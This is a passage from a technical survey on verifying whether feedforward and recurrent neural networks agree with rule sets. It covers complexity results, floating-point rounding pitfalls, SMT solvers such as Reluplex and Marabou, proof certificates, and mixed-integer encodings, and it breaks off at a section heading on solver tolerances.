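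Allowing a tolerance helps much more for sigmoid networks than for ReLU networks. On a bounded domain, a sigmoid network's output changes by at most K per unit of distance, where K can be computed from the weights. If every input lies within ε/K of some point on a grid, the largest output on the grid is within ε of the true maximum. The grid is finite, so an algorithm exists, although it may have to check exponentially many points. Isac and colleagues cite a result that finding the maximum to within a tolerance is NP-complete for all activation functions with a bounded rate of change, including the sigmoid and ReLU.

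### Quantised networks

Computers calculate with limited precision rather than with exact real numbers. A quantised network stores its weights in a format with a limited number of bits and rounds the result of every operation to that format. In a fixed-point format with b bits, f of them after the binary point, the available numbers are n/2^f for integers n from −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1. A floating-point format stores a sign, significant digits and an exponent, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with the numbers' magnitude. In the extreme case, a binarised network, each unit has only two possible outputs, and one can compile the network into a decision diagram.

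*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that, for a network already stored in a quantised format, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, as it is for exact ReLU networks. This holds even though quantisation makes the domain finite and rounding destroys linearity. The counterexample itself is the certificate, because each of its coordinates has no more bits than the format allows, and it can be checked by running the quantised network on it. Hardness follows from a network that evaluates a 3-SAT formula. That network uses only the parameters 0, 1/2 and 1, and its sums never exceed the number of clauses n, so about log n bits before the binary point are enough to run it without error.

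Alsmann and colleagues also consider the case where the user chooses the format in which to run a network with exact rational weights. The format is now part of the question, and its width is written as an ordinary number. Writing "1,000,000 bits" takes seven digits, but an input in that format can be a million bits long. A counterexample may then be exponentially longer than the question, so it no longer serves as a short certificate.

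What happens next depends on how one specifies the allowed inputs and outputs. Alsmann and colleagues compare two languages:

- Linear specifications are lists of linear equations and inequalities, such as x1 ≥ x2 + 0.1. The rule sets considered so far lead to specifications of this kind.
- Bit-vector specifications can refer to single bits of a number and combine the bits of two numbers with "and", "or" and "not". An example is "if the last bit of x1 is 1, the last bit of the output is 0".

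With linear specifications, they find that the problem remains NP-complete even if the width of the number format is part of the input. They again rely on the theorem that a linear program with a solution has a short one. Their argument for this case is brief and does not explain how rounding inside the network affects the linear program, which would matter most for very wide formats.

With bit-vector specifications, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete for fixed-point formats. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input length, with no limit on running time. It includes NP and coNP, and most theorists believe it is larger than both.

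### Why bits make the difference

Henzinger and colleagues proved in 2021 that verifying quantised networks against bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase in complexity to the richer specification language, not to quantisation as many readers had assumed, because the problem stays in NP with linear specifications. The width of the number format also matters, because the problem stays in NP even with bit-vector specifications when the networks are already quantised.

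Roughly, the mechanism records a machine's entire computation in the network's input. For a machine with m memory cells that runs for a million steps, the network has m inputs of a million bits each, and bit t of input i records what cell i contains at step t. The network outputs each input twice, once unchanged and once doubled. Doubling a binary number moves each bit by one place, which lines up a cell's content at one step with its content at the next. A single bitwise formula can then check all million steps at the same time. The formula and the network are short even though the record they check is long. A linear inequality cannot make this comparison because it treats each number as a whole.

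To prove that the problem is in PSPACE, Alsmann and colleagues read all the numbers in parallel, one bit at a time, starting with the least significant. At each step, their procedure stores only the current bit position, the carries, the guessed on/off state of each ReLU unit and enough information to verify the rounding. The size of the carries depends on the number of inputs and the size of the weights but not on the width of the format, so the procedure can check a number with exponentially many bits without storing the whole number.

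This doesn't work for floating-point formats in general. To add two floating-point numbers with different exponents, a computer first shifts one of them by the difference between the exponents. If the exponent field can be arbitrarily wide, the procedure might have to remember exponentially many bits for this shift. If the exponent field has constant width, the shift is bounded and the problem is again PSPACE-complete. This case covers the usual hardware formats, which tend to vary the precision more than the exponent. Without this restriction, Alsmann and colleagues know only that the problem is PSPACE-hard and belongs to NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose yes answers have certificates of at most exponential length that can be checked in exponential time.

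### Why a proof over the reals may not cover the program

Most solvers assume that the network computes with real numbers, but the program that runs the network rounds, which can turn agreement into disagreement. In exact arithmetic, the small network N and the faulty rule with the threshold x2 + 0.1 agree wherever both inputs are multiples of 0.1. In the usual 64-bit floating-point format, however, 0.2 + 0.1 is slightly larger than 0.3. At the input (0.3, 0.2), the rule's condition therefore fails and the rule outputs 0.2, while the network outputs 0.3. Because the rule's output jumps at the threshold, a rounding error in the seventeenth decimal place produces a gap of 0.1.

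The order of additions matters too. Suppose a unit adds a constant 100,000,000, an input x between 0 and 1, and a constant −100,000,000, and then applies ReLU. Over the real numbers, it outputs x. In 32-bit floating point, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so if the program adds the terms in the order listed, adding x changes nothing and the unit outputs 0 for every x. If the program adds the two constants first, the unit outputs x. A proof over the real numbers that the unit agrees with the rule "output x" is therefore correct, but only the second program follows the rule. Libraries and graphics processors set the order of additions for speed, and the user often doesn't know what it is.

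Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used such errors to construct attacks in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). For an already trained image classifier, they searched for images that a complete solver had declared robust, meaning that no small change would alter the label, and found small changes that did alter it when the network ran. They also constructed a network for which an incomplete verifier, which only computes bounds, gave wrong results. These attacks depended on the solver's arithmetic as well as the network's.

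A solver can control its own rounding errors and still be wrong about the deployed program. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish between bounding the network's output over the real numbers and bounding the output of the deployed program. They built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations in their environment and change their behaviour accordingly, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The unit in the example can act as such a detector. With x fixed at 1, it outputs 1 under one order of summation and 0 under the other, so later layers can use it as a switch. A verifier that adds the large constants first obtains the range [1, 1], which contains the value over the real numbers but not the 0 that another program computes.

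These networks were designed to mislead, and ordinary networks seldom contain constants of 100 million that cancel. In ordinary networks, a safety margin can often cover the rounding error. If a unit adds 100 products of size at most 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, standard bounds put the rounding error below 0.0006, whatever the order of addition. One can carry such bounds through the layers, subtract the total from the allowed tolerance, and prove agreement within what remains. This doesn't help with exact equality, or with labels at inputs where two outputs nearly tie.

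The alternative is to check the code itself, including its precision and order of operations. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. They wrote 912 verification problems in C, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and ran eight general software verifiers on them. On average, the verifiers solved about 11 percent correctly and gave a wrong verdict on about 3 percent. The problem is in theory no harder than for exact networks, since a network with a fixed number format has short counterexamples, but in practice the verifiers must account for the rounding of every operation. The fast methods for linear constraints also no longer apply directly.

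### Recurrent networks and finite automata

A recurrent network reads a sequence of symbols one at a time and feeds its hidden values back into itself. With ReLU units, each step has the form

h_t = ReLU(A h_(t−1) + B x_t + c),

where x_t encodes the current symbol and h_t is the list of hidden values. The natural rule set for sequences is a finite automaton. It has finitely many states, a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and an output for each state. An automaton with two states can, for example, accept exactly the strings that contain an even number of 1s.

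Even a single exact number can hold an unlimited amount of memory, as Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag used in the 1990s to simulate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A stack of bits becomes a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. The stack with a 1 on top of a 0 is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. With the clamp function from the hardness proof, which cuts numbers off below 0 and above 1, the operations on a stack q are:

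- Read the top bit: clamp(4q − 2). For 13/16, this is clamp(1.25) = 1.
- Remove the top bit b: 4q − (2b + 1). For 13/16, this leaves 13/4 − 3 = 1/4, the stack that contains only a 0.
- Add a bit b: q/4 + (2b + 1)/4.

Two stacks can represent the tape of a Turing machine, one for the part to the left of the current position and one for the part to the right. To choose between actions, the network uses ReLU(v + s − 1), which, for any v between 0 and 1, equals v if the control bit s is 1 and 0 if s is 0. For any given Turing machine, a fixed network of ReLU units can therefore carry out one step, and feeding its output back in carries out the next.

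Suppose a recurrent network simulates a machine in this way, running one step for every few symbols it reads, whatever the symbols are, and accepts once the machine has halted. The network agrees with the one-state "always reject" automaton exactly when the machine never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all machines, so agreement between recurrent ReLU networks and finite automata is undecidable.

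Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved a result of this kind in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their networks have a single hidden layer of ReLU units, and both the networks and the automata assign a weight to every string, as a language model does. An algorithm that tries all strings in order of length will still eventually find a counterexample if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and no algorithm can recognise every such case.

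Bounding the length of the strings makes the problem decidable but not necessarily feasible. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that the bounded problem is EXP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. This is because a bound of a billion takes only ten digits to write, and the network can simulate about that many steps of a computation. EXP-hardness is a stronger result than coNP-completeness, because some problems in EXP are proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm. It follows, without any conjecture, that deciding agreement has none either. If the bound is no larger than the network's description, however, one can unroll the loop into a feedforward network with one copy of the layers per symbol. A counterexample is then short, so the problem is again in coNP.

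Limited precision also restores decidability, because a network with finitely many possible hidden values is a finite automaton. With ten hidden units of 32 bits each, this automaton can have 2^320 states, or about 10^96, but an algorithm doesn't need to list them all. It can guess a counterexample symbol by symbol and store only the current states of the network and the rule automaton, so the problem is in PSPACE. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, because a network with one unit per memory cell can simulate any machine with that much memory.

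Allowing a tolerance ε also helps when comparing networks and automata that assign probabilities to strings. If each model's probabilities sum to 1, an algorithm can list strings until the rest have a total probability below ε under both models, so the two probabilities of any remaining string differ by less than ε. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that an algorithm can approximate the largest difference in this setting, though doing so is NP-hard even for strings of bounded length.

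### Iterating a small network

The loop can make agreement undecidable even without any input symbols and with very little memory. Suppose we repeatedly apply a feedforward network that maps two numbers to two numbers, beginning from a given starting point. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon showed in *Computability with Low-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (1994) that iterating a piecewise linear map of the plane can simulate any Turing machine. The two numbers hold the two stacks, and the first digits of one of them hold the machine's internal state. The base-4 encoding leaves gaps between numbers with different first digits, so a continuous function can switch from one linear formula to the next within these gaps. A ReLU network can therefore compute the map.

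Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every such network and starting point, whether the rule "the first number stays below 1/2" holds at every repetition. A single application of the network is easy to check because the network has only two inputs and a fixed depth, so the difficulty comes entirely from the unlimited number of repetitions.

The table lists the complexity of deciding whether a counterexample exists. The network and the rule set agree on all inputs exactly when there is no counterexample, so an entry of "NP-complete" means that deciding agreement is coNP-complete.

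| Model | Rules or specification | Does a counterexample exist? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, exact numbers | linear | NP-complete |
| Sigmoid or tanh, one hidden layer | linear | decidable |
| Sigmoid or tanh, any depth | linear | decidable if Tarski's problem is; otherwise unknown |
| Sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU | linear | decidable exactly if Tarski's problem is |
| Already quantised ReLU | linear or bit-vector | NP-complete |
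| ReLU, format width part of the question | linear | NP-complete |
| ReLU, fixed-point format or constant exponent width, width part of the question | bit-vector | PSPACE-complete |
| ReLU, general floating point, width part of the question | bit-vector | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Recurrent ReLU, exact numbers | finite automaton | undecidable |
| Recurrent ReLU, exact numbers, bounded string length | finite automaton | EXP-hard if the bound is written in digits |
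| Recurrent ReLU, fixed precision | finite automaton | PSPACE-complete |
| Iterated ReLU network on two exact numbers | one threshold at every repetition | undecidable |

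## Deciding agreement with SMT solvers

A network and a rule set agree if no input satisfies the conditions for a disagreement. General programs called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers can check whether such an input exists. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula can be true when its basic statements are claims in some mathematical theory, instead of the true-or-false variables used in 3-SAT. Here the theory is linear arithmetic over the real numbers, and a typical basic statement is x1 ≥ x2 + 0.1.

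### Cases, contradictions and learned clauses

Most SMT solvers combine two programs. A SAT solver replaces each inequality with a true-or-false variable and chooses values for the variables, ignoring what the inequalities mean. A theory solver then checks whether the resulting inequalities can all hold at once. If they cannot, it returns a subset of these choices that contradict each other, and the SAT solver adds a clause, called a conflict clause, that forbids this combination for the rest of the search.

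For the small network N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) on the unit square, four letters are enough:

- U: the first unit is on.
- V: the second unit is on.
- C: the rule's condition holds, so the rule outputs x1 and not x2.
- H: the network's output is higher than the rule's. If H is false, it is lower.

With the faulty rule, C means x1 ≥ x2 + 0.1. Suppose the SAT solver makes U, V and H true and C false. The theory solver must then find a point in the square with x2 < x1 < x2 + 0.1. It can return the earlier counterexample (0.55, 0.5), and the search ends.

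With the correct rule, C means x1 ≥ x2, and all 16 combinations are contradictory, as shown earlier. The solver does not have to test each one, because a learned clause can remove several at once:

- The clause "V" removes the eight combinations in which the second unit is off.
- The clause "not U or C" removes two more.
- The clause "U or not C" removes another two.
- The last four combinations add one clause each.

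After these seven conflicts, no choice of letters satisfies all the clauses, which proves that the network and the rule agree on the whole square.

### How Reluplex repairs a ReLU

An ordinary SMT solver may have to decide whether every ReLU unit is on or off before it finishes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids much of this work by building ReLU into the theory solver. It starts from the simplex method, which keeps a current value for every unknown. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds, and the method moves them back one at a time. Reluplex treats the condition h = ReLU(z) in the same way. The unit's weighted sum z and output h are separate unknowns that may violate this condition until the algorithm corrects them.

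Take the faulty rule in the case where it outputs x2. To avoid strict inequalities, we can ask for x1 − x2 ≤ 0.09 and for a network output y at least 0.05 above x2. Any solution is still a counterexample. One possible run goes as follows:

1. All unknowns start at 0, so the gap between the outputs is 0, which is too small.
2. Raising h1 to 0.05 raises y and closes the shortfall. But z1 is still 0, so h1 no longer equals ReLU(z1).
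3. Raising z1 to 0.05 repairs the first unit. Because z1 = x1 − x2, this also raises x1 to 0.05.
4. All conditions now hold. At the input (0.05, 0), the network outputs 0.05 and the rule outputs 0.

The run finds a counterexample without splitting any unit into "on" and "off" cases. Repairs do not always succeed, because fixing one unit can break another. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each unit and splits on a unit once its count reaches five, a threshold that worked well in experiments by Katz and colleagues.

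Between repairs, the algorithm tightens the bounds on the unknowns. On the unit square, z2 = x2 lies between 0 and 1, so the second unit is always on and needs no split. The first unit is unstable because z1 lies between −1 and 1. Under the correct rule, the first unit is on in the first case, where x1 ≥ x2 implies z1 ≥ 0, and off in the second. This leaves four linear programs, one for each combination of a rule case and a direction of disagreement. The second case of the faulty rule implies only that z1 is below 0.1, so the first unit remains unstable. Rules are therefore easier to check when their thresholds coincide with the points where the network's units switch on or off.

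Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units. After Reluplex split on about 10 percent of the units, tighter bounds often settled all the others. Even so, proving one property for 41 of the networks took 1.5 million splits and an average of 2.7 hours per network, and Reluplex timed out on the other four.

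### Marabou

Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that still splits on ReLU units when necessary, but by default uses a different procedure, DeepSoI, to look for a solution between splits.

DeepSoI first relaxes each ReLU to conditions that are easier to handle, such as h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Under these conditions h can be too large but never too small. The total violation,

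sum of (h_i − ReLU(z_i)) over all hidden units,

is therefore never negative, and it is 0 exactly when every unit computes its ReLU correctly. After step 2 of the run above, for example, it is 0.05, and after step 3 it is 0. DeepSoI tries to bring this sum down to 0 by a partly random search. If a split is needed, Marabou picks the unit that it estimates to have the largest effect on the sum.

Marabou also recomputes bounds layer by layer at each new stage of the search. After a split, the tighter bounds on one unit can fix units in later layers, which may make further splits unnecessary.

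Another improvement is to split without adding equations. Marabou does this by giving each unit an extra unknown a = h − z, which is never negative. The "on" case is then a ≤ 0 and the "off" case is h ≤ 0, so a split changes only bounds. Wu and colleagues found in measurements that avoiding new equations cut the running time of the simplex part by more than half.

A single Marabou query can contain several networks and additional constraints, so the user can encode a rule's conditions in the same query as the network. When there are ten inputs or fewer, Marabou can also divide the input ranges among several processors, which suits rule sets over a few measured quantities.

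### Rules fit well, but conflicts can be weak

SMT solvers suit rule sets because they accept formulas that nest "and", "or" and "not" to any depth. A user can enter a decision list or an M-of-N rule mostly as written, without expanding it into separate linear systems. The solver can also learn clauses that connect the rules to the network. In the running example, "not U or C" means that whenever the first unit is on, the rule's condition holds. The solver can then skip every combination in which the unit is on and the condition fails.

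A network with k unstable units can still require up to 2^k cases, and learned clauses help only if they are short. A clause with j literals excludes a fraction 2^(−j) of all combinations. Suppose a solver reaches a contradiction after eight nested choices. Forbidding those eight together excludes 1/256 of all combinations, all of which the solver had already ruled out. If it finds that two of the choices already contradict each other, it excludes a quarter of all combinations.

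Reluplex uses some of this information. If a contradiction that appears after the eighth split comes from the fifth, the solver undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth at once. But Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) point out in *PICID* that most neural network verifiers either mix the logical search with the arithmetic or separate the two so strictly that little information passes between them. Earlier attempts to find shorter conflicts often had to solve many additional linear programs.

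PICID connects Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL. Whenever Marabou finds a contradiction, PICID identifies the on/off choices used in the proof of that contradiction and turns only those into a clause.

According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), a solver can soundly reuse learned clauses from one query in another if both queries concern the same network and the second allows only inputs and outputs that the first allows. For a decision tree, clauses learned at one leaf do not in general carry over to another, because the leaves cover different inputs. But if the solver first searches the whole domain for an input that the network accepts, the clauses it learns remain valid at every leaf labelled "reject", because there it searches for accepted inputs in a smaller region.

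### The cost of exact arithmetic

General-purpose SMT solvers calculate with exact fractions, so rounding errors cannot make their answers wrong. But according to Katz and colleagues, exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic. A large network can require millions of simplex steps, in which the numerators and denominators may become very long.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four general SMT solvers on two ACAS Xu networks. They used eight queries, each checking whether a given output could reach a certain value, and in each case it could. With a limit of four hours per query, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Katz and colleagues attribute the gap to the general solvers' exact arithmetic and lack of direct support for ReLU, but the experiment does not show how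 much each contributed.

Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic. It measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds 10^−6. These checks make errors less likely but don't rule them out, so an "agree" verdict from such a solver isn't a proof.

### Experiments on equivalence

Most experiments with these solvers test robustness to small changes in an input. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* tests equivalence directly, using Z3 on a laptop with a limit of ten minutes per check. The experiments compare networks with other networks, so for rule sets they mainly show how such a solver handles the network part of the problem.

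In the first experiment, the networks learned to recognise ten-bit strings with at least three 1s in a row. Each check compared a network with one hidden layer to a network with two. The table gives the verdicts and times for equal outputs, two kinds of tolerance, and equal labels.

| Hidden units | Equal outputs | Sum of gaps below 5 | Largest gap below 10 | Equal labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 + 5 | differ, 0.04 s | agree, 35 s | agree, 48 s | differ, 0.2 s |
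| 20 and 10 + 10 | differ, 0.08 s | differ, 0.2 s | agree, 157 s | differ, 0.4 s |
| 35 and 15 + 15 | differ, 0.1 s | agree, 385 s | agree, 531 s | agree, 182 s |
| 50 and 20 + 20 | differ, 0.2 s | differ, 245 s | time limit | differ, 86 s |
| 100 and 30 + 30 | differ, 0.4 s | time limit | out of memory | differ, 240 s |
| 150 and 40 + 40 | differ, 0.5 s | time limit | out of memory | differ, 450 s |
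| 200 and 50 + 50 | differ, 0.8 s | time limit | out of memory | time limit |
| 300 and 60 + 60 | differ, 1.1 s | time limit | time limit | time limit |

Z3 found differences in exact outputs almost immediately, as expected for two separately trained networks. It proved agreement only for the three smallest pairs, the largest of which has 65 hidden units in all. If only bit strings count as inputs, running both networks on all 1,024 of them would have answered every question in the table within moments. The target is a simple rule set with eight conditions, one for each place where three 1s in a row can begin, so the same encoding could have compared each network with the rule set directly.

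The second experiment used networks that classify images of handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and up to 600 hidden units per pair. Z3 found a difference within two minutes in all but one check, where it ran out of memory. The third experiment used networks that steer a car to keep it in its lane, and each check compared two versions of one network from different stages of training. Z3 found in two seconds that their outputs were not identical. It could not decide within ten minutes whether the outputs always stay within 0.5 of each other, although 0.5 is about a quarter of the full steering range.

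The most informative test changed a few weights of a digit classifier with ten hidden units and compared the result with the original. After a change to one of the classifier's 7,960 weights and biases, Z3 proved agreement within each of the two tolerances in 30 seconds, but timed out when checking whether the labels were always equal. After a change to two of them, it timed out on all three checks. These timeouts occurred even though the two networks together have only 20 hidden units, and so at most 2^20 (about a million) activation patterns.

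A short calculation shows that some of these cases are easy. If a weight between a pixel and a hidden unit changes by at most 0.1, the unit's output changes by at most 0.1, since pixels lie between 0 and 1. Each output of the network then changes by at most 0.1 times the weight that connects it to that unit. Z3 receives only a separate formula for each network, so it has to derive from these formulas that the networks are nearly the same. When the two networks were exact copies with 4,000 hidden units each, Z3 still proved agreement in about 25 minutes. Success on identical copies is little evidence of how large a network the method can compare with a rule set, because a rule set never has the same internal structure as the network.

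### A network and the table it replaced

One of the ACAS Xu experiments comes closer to comparing a network with a rule set. Engineers originally stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and the 45 networks, which take up less than 3 megabytes, were meant to replace it. Katz and colleagues tested whether, when the two aircraft are far apart in height and the previous advice was "weak left", the network either repeats "weak left" or reports that there is no conflict.

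After about 11 hours and 116,697 splits, Reluplex found an input that violates this property and on which the network and the table differ. This confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had already revealed. The check covered only one property of the table, so the network could have differed from the table elsewhere even if the property had held. A full comparison would need queries for every row.

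### Certificates for an "agree" verdict

A counterexample is easy to check, but an "agree" verdict is reliable only if the solver covered every case correctly, and solvers have bugs and make rounding errors. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) therefore extends Marabou to record a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check.

The proof is a tree that follows the solver's splits. Each leaf contains a list of multipliers, one for each equation, and adding up the multiplied equations must give a contradiction. Take the correct rule in the case x1 ≥ x2, where both units are on. The equations are

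y − h1 − h2 = 0, h1 − z1 = 0, z1 − x1 + x2 = 0, h2 − z2 = 0, z2 − x2 = 0, x1 − r = 0.

With every multiplier equal to 1, the sum is y − r = 0, which contradicts both y > r and y < r. The checker only has to add six lines and does not depend on how the solver found the multipliers.

In general, let v be the list of unknowns, with lower bounds l and upper bounds u, and write the equations as Av = 0. The multipliers w turn them into a single equation c_1v_1 + … + c_nv_n = 0. They prove a contradiction if the left side is negative even at its largest:

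sum of c_i u_i over all c_i > 0, plus sum of c_i l_i over all c_i < 0, is less than 0.

By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever such a system has no solution, and the simplex method can produce them as it runs. The checker also confirms that each split covers both states of a unit and that each tightened bound follows from a permitted rule.

Isac and colleagues tested this on 113 ACAS Xu queries that Marabou had found to have no solution. Recording the proofs added 5.7 percent to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than solving the queries. The trees had 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per query. The multipliers failed the check at only 77 leaves, and the exact SMT solver cvc5 confirmed each of those in under 20 seconds. This suggests using a fast solver for most of the proof and an exact one to repair the few steps that fail. However,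 Isac and colleagues had to turn off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds because the proof system did not yet support them, so the 5.7 percent does not include the time lost by doing without them.

The size of the proofs is a bigger problem. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), it depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units. Many recorded steps are unnecessary. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace which steps the final contradictions depend on and delete the rest. Their best method shortened proofs by 37 to 82 percent on average, depending on the benchmark, and added 7 to 20 percent to the solving time. But if NP ≠ coNP, no such method can make the proofs short in every case.

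The checker must be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement that uses exact arithmetic, and proved by computer that its core is correct. On 90 queries about a robot's navigation network, the replacement averaged 106 seconds per proof, compared with 0.05 seconds for Marabou's checker. Desmartin and colleagues believe that better data structures could close much of this gap.

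PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so that an existing checker can verify them with exact arithmetic. More than 99 percent of its proofs passed. In one case PICID wrongly reported that a query had no solution, and checking the proof identified the steps that could have caused the error. The proofs do not cover preprocessing, in which Marabou simplifies the query before the search. A mistake there, or in the user's translation of the rules into constraints, could produce a valid proof that does not answer the original question.

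## Deciding agreement with mixed-integer programming

While SMT solvers search for any input on which the network and the rule set disagree, mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) can find the input on which they disagree most. A MILP maximizes or minimizes a linear function under linear constraints, and some of its variables must be integers. If the largest gap between the network's output and the rule set's is 0, the two agree exactly. If it is below ε, they agree within that tolerance.

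### Inequalities with a switch

A MILP has no "or", so the choice between the two states of a ReLU unit has to become a number. Let s be the unit's weighted sum plus bias and h its output, and suppose s always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The encoding adds one binary unknown a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ s
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ s − l(1 − a)

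If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force h = 0, and the second then requires s ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h = s, and the first then requires s ≥ 0. The remaining inequality in each case holds because s stays within its bounds. This is called the big-M encoding, after the traditional letter for a constant large enough to make an inequality redundant. Only unstable units need a binary variable, because a unit with u ≤ 0 is always off (h = 0) and a unit with l ≥ 0 is always on (h = s).

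Conditions in rules work the same way. For a condition w·x ≥ t, let M be a number that |w·x − t| never exceeds on the domain. A binary p then records whether the condition holds:

w·x − t ≥ −M(1 − p) and w·x − t ≤ M·p.

In a decision list with one condition per rule, a second binary variable q_i records whether rule i decides the output. It must satisfy q_i ≤ p_i and q_i ≤ 1 − p_j for every earlier rule j, and the q_i, including the one for the final "else", must add up to 1. The solver maximises y − r, where y is the network's output and r is the rule set's, and then maximises r − y in a second run.

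For the small network N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) on the unit square, the second unit is always on. The first needs a binary a, with l = −1 and u = 1. The correct rule has a single condition, x1 ≥ x2, so one binary c is enough for it. The complete program is:

- Domain: x1, x2 and r lie between 0 and 1
- Network: y = h + x2, with h ≥ 0, h ≥ x1 − x2, h ≤ a and h ≤ x1 − x2 + 1 − a
- Condition: −(1 − c) ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ c
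- Rule output: x1 − (1 − c) ≤ r ≤ x1 + (1 − c) and x2 − c ≤ r ≤ x2 + c

### Branch and bound

If a and c may take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes an ordinary linear program, called its linear relaxation. Every feasible point of the original program is also feasible in the relaxation, so the relaxation's maximum is an upper bound on the true gap.

The bound can be far too high. When x1 = x2, the first unit's weighted sum is 0 and so is its true output. But the relaxation only requires h ≤ a and h ≤ 1 − a, so with a = 0.5 the output can reach 0.5. If someone had carelessly set the bounds to −10 and 10, the constraints would be h ≤ 10a and h ≤ 10(1 − a), and the output could reach 5. In general, the relaxation allows any h up to

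u(s − l)/(u − l),

a straight line that meets the graph of ReLU at s = l and s = u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that this is the best possible relaxation of a single ReLU if nothing but l and u is known about s. A solver can shrink the error by finding better bounds or by branching. It can also add constraints that use what is known about the inputs from which s is computed. In the small network, for example, h ≤ x1 always holds, and adding this constraint rules out h = 0.5 at the input (0, 0).

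Branching means choosing a binary variable with a fractional value and solving two new problems, one with the variable fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1. The table shows the upper bounds on y − r for the correct rule.

| Subproblem | Bounds −1 and 1 | Bounds −10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 1 | 5.5 |
| c = 1 (rule outputs x1) | 0.5 | 5 |
| c = 0 (rule outputs x2) | 0.5 | 5 |
| c and a both fixed (four cases) | 0 | 0 |

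For r − y, the first relaxation gives 0.5, and fixing c lowers this to 0. The largest gap in either direction is therefore 0, which proves agreement on the whole square. The solver can avoid some splits by recomputing the bounds after each branch. Once c = 1, x1 − x2 cannot be negative, so the first unit is always on and the gap is 0 without a split on a. The case c = 0 works the same way, with the unit always off.

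On larger problems the solver also keeps the largest gap it has found at an actual input, and it can discard every subproblem whose upper bound is no higher than this gap. If the question is only whether the gap stays below ε, the solver can stop as soon as the highest remaining bound falls below ε or some input reaches a gap of ε.

### What happens exactly at a threshold

The faulty rule outputs x1 if x1 ≥ x2 + 0.1 and x2 otherwise. When the condition holds, the first unit is on and the gap is 0. Otherwise r = x2, so the gap equals the first unit's output. With the original bounds, the relaxation allows a gap of up to 0.55 in this case. But since x1 < x2 + 0.1, the unit's upper bound can be lowered to 0.1, which reduces the relaxation's maximum gap to 0.1.

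A typical solution, (0.6, 0.5), is not a counterexample, because the condition holds there and the rule and the network both output 0.6. The encoding also allows the "otherwise" case at this input because it replaces x1 < x2 + 0.1 with x1 ≤ x2 + 0.1. The true gap approaches 0.1 but never reaches it.

MILP solvers do not support strict inequalities. According to the manual for Gurobi, a commercial solver, requiring x to be greater than y leaves unspecified how much greater it must be. The user therefore has to replace each strict inequality with one of two substitutes.

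- Include the boundary in both cases. The program then covers every real disagreement, so a largest gap below ε proves agreement, but it may also report disagreements that do not exist.
- Leave a margin δ, so that the second case becomes x1 ≤ x2 + 0.1 − δ. With δ = 0.001, the largest gap is 0.099, at inputs such as (0.599, 0.5), which are real counterexamples. But the program no longer covers inputs in the strip between the two cases.

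The difference matters most for labels. For example, the rule "accept if x ≥ 0.5, otherwise reject" agrees everywhere between 0 and 1 with a network that computes ReLU(x) and accepts if the output is at least 0.5. But if the encoding includes the boundary in both cases, the rule may also reject at x = 0.5, and the solver reports a disagreement there. A margin of 0.001 removes this false disagreement, but it would also hide a real one with a network that starts accepting at 0.4995.

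### Solver tolerances

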